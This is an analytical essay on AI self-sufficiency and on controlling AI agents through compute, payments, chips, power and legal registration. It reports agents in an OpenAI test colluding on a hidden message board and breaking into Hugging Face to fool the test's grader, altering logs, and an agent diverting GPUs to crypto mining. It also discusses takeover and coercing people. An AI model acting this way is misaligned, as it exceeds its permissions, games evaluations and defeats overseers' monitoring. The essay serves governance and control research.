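Cotra's test depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI might know how to run a power station but have no robots there because people still do the work. She considers this an advantage because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own production as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years after the technology was ready.

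In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also defines three milestones on the way to full automation:

- **Adequacy:** machines can produce something in an industry without people, however badly.
- **Parity:** removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would increase output.

Farming has not reached adequacy. Cotra supposes that yields would fall by well over 90 per cent without tractors and other machines, and by 100 per cent without people, because the machines would sit idle. The two losses add up to more than 100 per cent because people and machines need each other. The share of work that machines do can therefore be a misleading measure of self-sufficiency, since machines can do nearly all of the work and still produce nothing by themselves.

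Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything from power stations to chip factories. She thinks research is close to adequacy and could reach parity and then supremacy within several years. The resulting systems would learn new skills from much less data, so automating production would mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough robots. Lee objects mostly to this last step.

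### Hands, repairs and the knowledge inside a fab

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years, and she considers it more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. He puts the chance of it happening within twenty years at less than 10 per cent, and the chance of it never happening at 10 to 20 per cent. He would not be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years, so they disagree mainly about the physical world.

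Lee first argues that it is harder for a robot to pick something up without crushing it than to dance, because a human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, adds the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers may lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, and therefore the data to train a robot. Other kinds of sensor might make up for this, as radar and lidar do for the weaknesses of cameras in self-driving cars. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. Lee partly concedes the point about hands, because cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned other machines with, say, bigger knobs.

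Coefficient Giving's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note from a grant-making organisation, gives some support to Cotra's view that the problem is with robots' brains. It cites an Epoch AI finding that the largest models for robotic manipulation are trained with only about 1 per cent of the computing power used for leading models in other fields. The main shortage appears to be data. Fixing that may require putting many robots to work in the real world, which Lee expects to be slow.

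Durability is a harder problem for the argument that AI could sustain itself. A human body can work for decades, but the prototype robot Lee imagines costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. The number of working robots, like the stock of chips, is annual production multiplied by average lifetime. If factories build 500,000 robots a year, 2.5 million are available for work when each lasts five years, but fewer than 10,000 when each lasts a week and nobody can repair it.

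Lee bases his caution on earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. They worked, and the company has grown a great deal, but they are still not everywhere. Self-driving cars also took much longer than he expected to go from handling 99 per cent of situations to handling nearly all of them. Both examples are good reasons to be cautious about forecasts, but Lee cannot say exactly why the delivery robots spread slowly. If the reason was low profits, as he suspects, the example is weaker evidence about an industry with a strong financial reason to automate.

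Lee, Cotra and Collier disagree about how much replacing fab workers would increase chip production. Lee asks whether it would make a fab run much faster or only save the workers' salaries. Cotra and Collier answer that the gain would come from building more fabs, because demand for AI chips exceeds supply and trained workers are scarce. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable but thinks the obstacle may be tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have but nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs.

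Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest from textbooks and experiments, though it would do the job badly at first. The profit argument works best for the valuable steps near the end of the supply chain. Collier points out that companies have less reason to automate the many obscure suppliers further up, but Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those. Her forecast therefore requires AI to become very good at unfamiliar physical work as well as the most profitable work.

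She also allows for a route that doesn't involve humanoid robots. A highly intelligent AI might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves and need neither a modern fab nor a mechanical hand. Lee accepts that this could happen but thinks the technology might take decades to develop. The debate doesn't settle the question, and production figures and the history of delivery robots provide little evidence about machines that don't exist.

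### How quickly factories could build the robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. If the trend continued, annual production would reach about 75 million in 2031. They warn against relying on this projection, because a small industry can double much more easily than a large one and most buyers want today's humanoids for research or marketing, not for useful work. By comparison, output of industrial robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, takes about eight years to double.

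They found that the first component to run out would be the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The humanoid in their calculations has six planetary reducers, which are one of several types. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 such humanoids if nobody else buys any. Robots with highly dexterous hands could need three or more times as many reducers. But the limit can rise, because reducers are much easier to make than chips and Chinese suppliers are investing heavily.

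Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become useful at the end of 2027, so demand for them surges. By the end of 2030, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year and might plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. Reaching 10 million would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's largest plants and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. The estimates don't count robots helping to build more robots, which could speed up production later.

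These figures make Cotra's ten-year forecast considerably easier to believe than the possibility of self-sufficiency within five years. Even if demand surges on time, the lower estimate gives only a few million humanoids by early 2031, while Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people. The numbers don't correspond exactly, because specialised machines could replace some of those people. By 2036, ten million new robots a year, each lasting five years, would give a working stock approaching 50 million. The number of robots might then no longer be the main obstacle, but they would still have to be capable and durable enough.

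### How many people would have to stay

Lee expects firms to find it cheaper to pair specialised robots with people than to replace the people entirely. A robot fixed to the factory floor might do 90 per cent of a job while a person brings it parts and repairs it. As the machines improve, they take over 95 or even 99 per cent of each job, people do the rest, and firms expand production. If automation cuts the human work in each chip by 99 per cent while production grows a hundredfold, the industry needs as many workers as before.

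Lee and Cotra also discuss a weaker milestone, in which an AI makes all the decisions, watches people through cameras and tells them what to do through earpieces. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra asks whether a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did everything else. Lee thinks not, because the remaining jobs are in too many places. If a robot at a mine can do all but 1 per cent of the work, somebody still has to be at that mine to do the rest.

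The number of people it needs matters for control because an AI could coerce or recruit a thousand people much more easily than tens of millions. Cotra thinks that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing helpers could become very important. Coefficient Giving observes that some people have already come to believe an AI system is sentient and have tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes.

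Coefficient Giving also calls self-sufficiency a prerequisite for "any durable AI takeover" and attributes the argument to Cotra. Cotra herself argues only that extinction requires self-sufficiency, because AI systems that killed every human before they could maintain themselves would destroy themselves too. She considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work. The systems could also become self-sufficient after taking over, by persuading or forcing people to build what the systems lacked.

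An AI can depend on people without being under their control. A government can rule the farmers and electricians it depends on if it can prevent or punish a mass refusal to work. An AI that needed people in the same way would have good reason to keep them alive, but not to obey them. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for clear evidence of self-sufficiency before introducing measures to control AI.

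### Who goes without when chips are scarce

Memory is in very short supply. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that in 2026 AI data centres will use about 70 per cent of the world's DRAM, the main type of working memory. Three companies make about 90 per cent of all DRAM. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, a specialised form of DRAM that uses the same wafers as the ordinary kind. It sells for roughly 30 per cent more, so manufacturers have shifted production towards it.

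Higher spending on memory chips has so far done little to increase supply. *Cơn khát AI khiến giá RAM tăng phi mã*, a Vietnamese report on memory prices, reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost five times its level a year earlier, while the volume sold grew by only about 4 per cent. The price of one common memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* cites a forecast that DRAM capacity will grow by 50 per cent between 2026 and 2028, when new factories are due to open.

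Estimates of when the shortage will end vary. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028. SK Hynix, one of the three main manufacturers, expects demand to exceed capacity until 2030. Both companies sell memory and have some interest in persuading customers to order early. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that the new factories could eventually produce too much memory, which would make it cheap.

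So far, the shortage has hurt other buyers more than AI companies. According to the Vietnamese report, smartphone shipments fell by about 20 per cent in the third quarter, and PC shipments fell from 78.5 million to 62.7 million. AI companies can pay more and commit further ahead. Some suppliers now ask for contracts of up to five years and 25 to 30 per cent of the price in advance. Hindustan Times reports that SK Hynix has sold all its DRAM through 2029, but Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*, a Czech report on the company's results, says only that long-term deals cover more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. Either way, buyers without contracts have less to choose from.

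A self-sustaining agent would usually be a buyer of that kind. It would probably rent machines instead of buying memory, but expensive memory raises the rent too, and doubling the server price in the earlier freelance example was enough to turn a profit into a loss. The agent has no special disadvantage, though, because a student or a small firm would face the same price, and an agent that earned more than they did could outbid them. The price affects a worm even less, because a worm doesn't pay for the machines it uses.

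Limits on building data centres affect AI more directly. The Vietnamese report cites a count of at least 45 data-centre projects, worth $68 billion, that stalled or fell behind schedule in the second quarter of 2026. It also describes local opposition in the United States over land, electricity, cooling and the cost of living. In a September survey by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 65 per cent of respondents opposed an AI data centre near their homes and 11 per cent supported one. The count of projects doesn't separate delays caused by a lack of electricity from those caused by residents' objections.

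Fewer data centres mean less computing power for AI as a whole, but the companies that run them still decide who uses it. So neither shortage gives anyone a way to stop a particular system. A memory manufacturer with five-year contracts knows which companies will receive its chips, but it would need those companies' help to find out which agents run on them.

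## Governing a system through the resources it is given

A cloud company can control an agent much more easily than a memory manufacturer can, because it issues the agent's account, bills by the hour and can end the rental within minutes. People who doubt that self-sustaining systems will escape control usually have a supplier like this in mind.

A supplier can control a system through a resource if four conditions hold:

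1. The supplier can see the flow of the resource.
2. It can tell which system is using it.
3. It is willing to cut the flow.
4. The system cannot get the resource, or something that does the same job, from anyone else.

The supplier also has to act in time, which requires

*t*(see) + *t*(attribute) + *t*(decide) + *t*(cut) < *t*(limit)

Cutting off a system's resources works only if the cut takes effect before the system does the damage or finds another supply. The response time includes noticing the flow of resources, tracing it to the system, deciding what to do and making the cut take effect. Suppose a cloud company can close an account in five minutes, but its staff take three days to read a complaint and another day to decide that the customer is at fault. The response takes about four days, and closing the account faster would save at most five minutes.

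### Where the conditions fail

Data centres measure electricity and computing time because they charge for them, so the first condition is usually the easiest to meet. Metering is a good way to detect a system that is growing, but it shows little about what the resources are used for. An agent that is breaking into a network may use no more power than one that is fixing a spreadsheet, so metering is a poor way to detect a system that misuses a normal allowance.

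It is harder to trace an action to the AI agent responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. A supplier doesn't always need to identify the agent responsible, because it can close the whole account. But this also stops any harmless work on the account, so the supplier may be reluctant to do it.

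Suppliers can also be reluctant because the system may be a paying customer or the alarm may be false. Arbel and colleagues add that a business may avoid checking its customers because it can't easily be blamed for what it didn't know.

Whether a system can replace a resource depends on how many suppliers refuse it. A refusal by one cloud company may delay an agent by an afternoon, while a refusal by all of them could end its operations. Some resources are also harder to replace than others. An agent might have several ways to reach the internet but only one place to run.

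### The levers compared

The table applies these conditions to six resources. The response times are rough and start when somebody decides to act.

| Lever | Who holds it | Response time | Likely substitutes | Harm to other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The model's developer | Seconds to minutes | Another developer's model, or one with public weights | Small for one account, large if the developer withdraws the model |
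| Rented computing power | Cloud companies | Minutes | Another cloud company, or stolen computing power | Small for one account, large for a whole data centre |
| Payments | Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | Immediate for new payments, but days to months if the system has savings | Cryptocurrency, prepaid credit, or a helper's account | Honest customers may lose access by mistake |
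| Electricity | Data-centre operators and power companies | Seconds, or longer with backup power | Generators, or copies in another place | Everyone in the building, or everyone on that part of the grid |
| Chips | Manufacturers, and governments that control exports | Years, because existing chips wear out slowly | Older chips, smuggled chips, or more efficient software | Shortages and higher prices for other buyers |
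| Repair | Technicians and makers of spare parts | Days to years, depending on what breaks | Spare machines, other repair firms, and perhaps eventually robots | Failures affect everyone who shares the equipment |

No control in the table acts quickly, affects only the intended agent, and withholds a resource that is hard to replace. A developer can close one account without affecting other users, but the agent may be able to switch to a public model. Cutting the electricity to a data centre stops every model inside, including any that a hospital or bank may be using. Chips are the hardest of these resources to replace, but withholding them does not stop an agent in the short term.

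Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, plans for the worst cases, in which a system is already outside everyone's control. He lists five kinds of infrastructure that a system needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, production and robots. He proposes three levels of response, in proportion to the danger. At the lowest, people isolate particular systems or rely on automatic switches. At the next, they shut down networks and deny the system computing power. At the highest, they shut down power and production and accept catastrophic harm because they expect the alternative to be worse.

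The third condition is most likely to fail at that last step, because cutting the power also threatens people's food, medicine and life support. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing society for a shutdown, for instance by securing food and drug supplies. Leaders who expected the harm to be manageable would be more likely to act. He also warns that people must remove the system before they restore the infrastructure, since dormant copies could restart.

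His plan doesn't cover how people would detect such a system or confirm what it was doing. He thinks a response should still work if they do this badly, and that the extreme cases he has in mind may often be easier to detect. But he concedes that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions. In the best-documented incident so far, people took far longer to detect the problem and decide what to do than to carry out the shutdown.

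### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test on OpenAI's computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

The test, called ExploitGym, has agents turn known software flaws into working attacks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. They attacked mainly to find out how the program that scored the test worked, so that they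 could fool it.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The test was supposed to produce hacking, so an alert about hacking may not have seemed strange.

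On July 4 the agents' activity overwhelmed an internal service that supplied them with software. The next day OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. It rebuilt the service, closed some of the routes the agents had used, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet just after midnight on July 8, Greenwich time. Closing particular routes had not met the fourth condition, because the agents found others.

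The attack on Hugging Face's systems began on July 11. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access on several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only after July 19, when another alert led it to investigate an intrusion into its own systems. It found login details for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail because it was how OpenAI found out.

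Hugging Face, the victim, had therefore stopped the attack a week before OpenAI, which owned the agents, knew about it. Hugging Face didn't control the computers the models ran on, but it could see the damage and had good reason to act. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time if it had understood what they were doing.

Once OpenAI understood the problem, its control over computing power worked. It stopped the active ExploitGym runs on July 20 and began blocking the test throughout the company. By July 23 it believed it had shut down everything running that family of models, and it locked away the weights. On July 29 it found one more version with little traffic and shut that down too. The agents had run commands on other organisations' machines, but they hadn't moved the models there, so they still depended on OpenAI's computers.

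OpenAI stopped the test 23 days after the June alert, nine days after the first intrusion into Hugging Face, and about one day after the alert that finally led it to act. The attack had already slowed before anyone at OpenAI intervened. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and METR doesn't know why. OpenAI was partly lucky, and stopping the test is weak evidence that it could have stopped agents that were trying to leave.

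Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says the leaders in charge of incidents did not know about the message board, or did not see its importance, when they dealt with the damage in early July.

The test in June continued because nobody was convinced that it had to stop. OpenAI now expects staff to pause worrying activity unless they can establish that the alert is false. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes after its monitors detect the activity, and gives them another 30 minutes to check. It is also building tools to halt every test of a given kind, and to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

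OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company made that judgement after studying the incident, and staff also received an alert in June. The new rule is therefore probably more important than the new monitoring, provided staff follow it when a pause would be expensive.

The incident also raises doubts about the records people use to monitor agents. METR found that agents had altered the recorded results of some commands in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though all the changes it saw were small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different runs, which they may. One advantage of monitoring computing power as well as the agent's own account of its work is that a meter on a separate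 machine would be harder for the agent to alter.

Investigating what the agents had done was also expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credit over six days, and it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. A cloud company with thousands of suspicious customers couldn't investigate each one this way.

METR's 2026 risk report concluded more generally that unauthorised deployments of AI agents were not very robust to efforts to find and remove them.

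### Computing power diverted to mining

*Let It Flow* (Wang et al., 2025) describes a smaller case, in which a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME. One morning the cloud company's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers, including some that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the alerts kept returning, and a comparison with the training records showed that the traffic coincided with periods when the agent was running code. The agent had diverted some of the training GPUs to mining, although its tasks did not call for this.

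In this case, the cloud company noticed the problem in the traffic, but only the customer had the records to show which program had caused it. Metering only GPU hours might not have revealed the mining, since the GPUs were supposed to be busy.

Cryptocurrency mining turns computing power into money, which could help an agent sustain itself only if it also controlled the wallet and spent the proceeds on somewhere else to run. The ROME case doesn't show an agent doing either. While the agent remained on the training servers, the team could stop it by ending the run.

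### What a spending cap can do

A spending cap limits an agent even if nobody notices anything wrong. It also gives people more time to respond. Suppose an agent needs $1,000 of inference to complete an attack. If it can spend its whole monthly budget at once, it might finish in an hour. With a cap of $100 a day, it needs ten days, so even a cloud company that takes four days to respond can stop it. A daily cap is therefore safer than a monthly cap that allows the same total.

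OpenAI's data suggest that computing limits also affect how agents behave. The longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to explore beyond its permitted environment and join the message board. Impossible tasks made this worse. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Stopping agents that had made no progress might have prevented much of the trouble, but it would also have made the test less useful, because OpenAI gave agents large budgets to find out the most they could do.

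Limiting each agent's resources doesn't limit what the agents can do together. If 1,200 agents each have $50, the group has $60,000, and every new agent adds to it. During the Hugging Face incident, individual agents ran low on budget, but the message board preserved what they had learned. The agent that started the main board had a designated successor, which sent hundreds of assignments to others. OpenAI, which didn't know the group existed, launched more batches of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of them joined the board.

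The group even used the individual budgets to find volunteers. METR describes agents that sought out others with little budget left, which had less to lose, and persuaded them to try experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would give the rest of the group useful information.

A shared cap for the whole group avoids this problem, but one runaway agent can use up the money the others need. A firm could combine the two by giving each agent a small allowance and capping total spending regardless of the number of agents. This works only while every agent depends on the firm's money. An agent with its own income can spend past the cap, so caps are better at keeping a sponsored system from becoming self-sustaining than at controlling one that already is.

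### Screening customers

When an agent rents computing power from a cloud company that doesn't know it, the company has to find out who it is dealing with. It can ask for identity documents, check the source of payment and look for unusual patterns of use. Banks already do much of this. American banks must have procedures for forming a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity, and rules against money laundering require them to watch for suspicious payments.

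Cloud companies have had fewer duties. American sanctions law forbids them to serve certain people and organisations, so they have a reason to check names against official lists. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that they also verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal had not become a binding rule by mid-2025. It also targeted foreign hackers and would not have required a company to find out whether an AI agent controlled an American customer's account.

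An identity check shows who opened an account, but not necessarily who is using it. An agent could get an account through a willing helper, a stolen identity or a company. Arbel and colleagues point out that many US states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing its owners, so even a genuine company name may not reveal who owns the company.

Strict checks would also burden students and small firms, most of whom have nothing to do with self-sustaining agents. One compromise is to check only customers who rent enough GPUs to run a very large model. An agent couldn't easily avoid the check by splitting one copy across several cloud companies, because the machines running it have to exchange data very quickly. But the threshold would miss smaller models, including some that can already copy themselves in tests.

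### The resource constraint thesis

Customer screening makes the supplier responsible for stopping an agent, whereas Arbel and colleagues want the law to give the agent a reason to stop itself. Their "resource constraint thesis" is that an agent needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve its goal, so whoever controls those resources has leverage over what it does. The agent only has to recognise that it can't achieve its goal without resources and act accordingly. It doesn't have to fear punishment or care about survival.

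One proposal is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and a public register would identify its owners. The AI manager would have a secret digital key that lets it act for the company. It could then give other agents limited permissions, such as to buy things for up to $100. Before making a deal, a business would check the agent's credentials against the register, which would take a fraction of a second.

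This would make it easier to find a responsible person when an agent causes harm. Arbel and colleagues also expect it to solve the harder problem of deciding what counts as one agent. A manager that gives its key to an agent with different goals may lose all the company's money, so it has reason to share control only with agents whose goals match its own. Companies whose managers choose badly will run out of money and close. Over time, the surviving companies should each behave like a single agent with fairly consistent goals. Courts could then influence them through fines and damages without knowing how many AI copies each company contained.

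The threat of losing assets deters harm only if the company has enough to lose. Suppose a harmful act would earn it *G*, a court would order damages of *D*, the company owns *A*, and the chance of being caught is *p*. If it cares only about the average result, it refrains when

*p* × min(*D*, *A*) > *G*

Suppose a company can gain $10,000 from an act but has a 20 per cent chance of being caught and owing $100,000 in damages. A rich company expects to lose $20,000, so it refrains. A company that owns only $5,000 expects to lose $1,000, or $3,000 if the court also takes the $10,000 it gained, so the act still pays.

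If Ball is right that competition will keep self-sovereign agents poor, courts will have little to take from them. The agents that METR saw volunteering for risky experiments were in a similar position. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally risk only what they have invested. They note that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital, and they want judges to use this power aggressively. That would help when the owner has money and lives somewhere the court can reach.

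Lawsuits also take months or years, far longer than the attack on Hugging Face lasted. Liability might deter an agent from starting an attack, but people would still need a faster way to stop an agent that miscalculated or didn't respond to incentives.

### Agents outside the law

An agent could try to avoid these rules by secretly copying its weights elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues reply that weights in a folder can't do anything, like DNA in a test tube. To run, the copy would need computing power, which it would struggle to buy without a company of its own because sellers would prefer registered customers they could sue. A legal copy would need a share of the original's money, which would also discourage unlimited copying.

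Arbel and colleagues don't think sellers' preferences would be enough, for four reasons. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had a chance to check its credentials. Some agents will lie about their identity. Some customers, such as buyers of illegal goods, prefer anonymity. Some businesses will choose not to ask for credentials. They therefore want the law to require agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and to require businesses to check that they have. A business that didn't check might share liability for the harm.

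Such a law would exclude unregistered agents from much of the ordinary economy, but some sellers would still accept them, perhaps at a higher price. That may be enough to stop a poor agent. A successful criminal agent could pay the higher price, and a worm that runs on stolen GPUs wouldn't need a seller. The worm is still constrained by its need for computing power, but it has no assets that the law could threaten, so the owners of the machines have to find and remove it.

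Countries would also have to cooperate, since an agent could rent machines wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognise one another's registers, as they already recognise foreign companies. They admit this would be slow, but expect rules in a few large economies to put pressure on other countries to follow.

An agent might obey the law only until it was rich enough to do what it liked, and an A-corp would help it become rich. Arbel and colleagues answer that without A-corps the agent would look for resources in less visible ways, and that a legal route to wealth makes breaking the law less attractive. Other A-corps that profit from trade would also have reason to help stop one that turned against people. This is plausible while the courts can still seize that A-corp's property, but less so if a large group of A-corps would gain by acting together.

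The human owners of an A-corp would keep some control because they could take the profits and close the company. This would restore part of the power that a sponsor loses when an agent has its own wallet. But Arbel and colleagues expect that some owners would do better by letting a profitable AI manager spend part of the money on its own goals. They also accept that A-corps might come to control much of the economy, but say people could still vote to tax them, restrict their size or keep them out of critical industries. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this because they expect people to lose political influence as their work becomes less needed.

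## What firms and other organisations show about control through money and supplies

Companies already have much of what Arbel and colleagues would give AI agents, including property, contracts and managers who spend other people's money. For decades, economists and sociologists have studied how investors and suppliers control such organisations, and what changes when an organisation can fund itself.

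### Power as the other side of dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. He treated power as a property of the relation between two parties. B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A can provide, and falls as B finds it easier to get elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome if it tried. Emerson's premise is that the two are equal:

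power of A over B = dependence of B on A

Two parties that trade usually depend on each other, so each has some power over the other. An AI agent needs its cloud company's machines, and the company wants the agent's fees. The company has a large advantage if it has thousands of customers and the agent knows of no other supplier. That advantage shrinks or disappears if the agent's fees make up half of the company's income.

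Emerson thought that lopsided relations were unstable, because the stronger party is tempted to use its power and the weaker one then has reason to look for a way out. He listed four changes that would restore the balance. Applied to the agent and the cloud company, they are:

- The agent needs less from the company, for instance because it switches to a smaller model.
- The agent finds another supplier.
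- The company comes to value the agent's business more.
- The company loses its alternatives, for instance because its customers act together and it can't replace one with another.

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) builds resource dependence theory on similar ideas. It examines how outsiders control an organisation through the resources it needs, and its case studies include American defence contractors. It also proposes five ways for managers to reduce this dependence, which *Resource Dependence Theory* (Hillman, Withers and Collins, 2009) uses to organise a review of later research. A firm can merge with a supplier or buy it, form joint ventures, use its board of directors, take political action, or replace its chief executive. Buying the supplier can end the dependence outright. The other methods mostly make outsiders friendlier or more predictable,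 which may be all the firm needs.

*More than a Metaphor* (Wry, 2013) considers resource dependence arguably the most comprehensive of the organisational theories that appeared around the same time. Its breadth makes it somewhat imprecise. Emerson left it to experiments to determine exactly how need and alternatives combine, and thought that no single measure of dependence would suit every case. The theory can therefore predict that a second supplier will weaken the first one's control, but not by how much. It also describes what A *could* make B do. Of the four conditions for control through supply, it covers the supplier's willingness to cut the flow and the lack of substitutes, but barely addresses whether the supplier notices anything wrong.

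### What investors gain by paying in instalments

Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, rarely hand over all the money at once. They give a company enough to reach its next goal, and then it has to ask for more. Suppose a company spends $500,000 a month and discovers in the fourth month that its product is hopeless. If its investors gave it $6 million at the start, the founders can carry on for another eight months, but if they gave it $2 million, the money runs out at about the time of the discovery and the investors can decline to provide more.

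*Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) examined a random sample of 794 companies and found that investors monitored them more often in industries with fewer tangible assets, more spending on research, and higher market values relative to book value. Investors risk losing more in these industries. If they close a software company, for example, they have no factory to sell, and its managers have had more freedom to spend the money badly. The finding shows that experienced investors behave as if staging, or providing money in rounds, works, though it doesn't measure how many bad projects they stopped.

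Venture capitalists also want more than the power to refuse the next payment. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003) examines 213 investments by 14 venture capital partnerships in 119 companies. The contracts assign income rights, voting rights and board seats separately, and often tie them to the company's performance. Founders who miss a target may therefore lose control of the board while the company still has cash.

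Angel investors, individuals who put their own money into companies that are often less than a year old, do without many of these controls. Wong found that they seldom took board seats, and that when they did, the founders usually kept control of the board. There was also little evidence that they used staged payments. So providing money doesn't automatically give an investor control over how a company spends it. Someone has to write the conditions into the agreement and enforce them.

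Refusing to pay also works quickly only if the recipient has little saved. In 2016 the JPMorgan Chase Institute, the bank's research arm, reported on the accounts of 597,000 small American firms. It calculated how long each could pay its usual bills if no more money came in. The median was 27 days, and a quarter of the firms could last less than 13. Some could last longer by paying bills late or sending staff home. Still, a lender or large customer who cuts off a typical small firm can expect an effect within weeks. The agent in the earlier example, with $9,000 in savings and costs of $100 a day, could last 90 days, longer than about three quarters of these firms.

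### What managers do with money they didn't have to ask for

Large, profitable firms can go for years without asking investors for money. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that this weakens shareholders' control over managers. He defined free cash flow as the cash left after a firm has funded every project expected to return more than investors could earn elsewhere. If a firm brings in $100 million and has $40 million of such projects to fund, its free cash flow is $60 million. Shareholders would be better off receiving that money, but managers may prefer to keep it because a bigger firm gives them more power, their pay tends to rise with sales, and growth creates senior jobs into which they can promote people. They would have to explain what the $60 million was for if they had to raise it from investors, but they can avoid doing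 so because the firm already has it.

*The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (Stulz, 2025) explains why competition may not correct this. Managers whose firm owns very profitable assets can waste the proceeds with little risk that the firm will fail. Such a firm is perhaps the closest business equivalent to an agent that has passed break-even, because its mistakes are no longer likely to shut it down.

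Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and in 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28 per cent of the total for the 200 leading firms in a business magazine's survey. Demand for oil had meanwhile fallen, so the industry needed to shrink. Its managers kept exploring, although what they found was worth an estimated 60 to 90 cents for each dollar spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought the owner of a department store chain, and Exxon bought an office equipment maker. Share prices tended to fall when oil companies announced more exploration and to rise when they announced less, which suggests that investors thought the companies were wasting money on it.

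Shareholders still had other ways to control managers. Jensen recommended debt, because a lender who isn't paid can take the firm to a bankruptcy court. Managers who only promise higher dividends can cut them later, although the share price usually falls sharply when they do. An outsider could also buy the firm and change how it was run. According to Jensen, shareholders gained over $17 billion in total from three large oil mergers, and the threat of a takeover was enough to make Phillips and Unocal return money to their shareholders.

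These levers took a long time to work. Oil prices started to climb in 1973, but the three mergers took place between 1981 and 1984. This may be partly because takeovers of giant companies had been very rare. Jensen, in *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, counts only seven deals worth a billion dollars or more before 1980, compared with 36 in 1985 alone.

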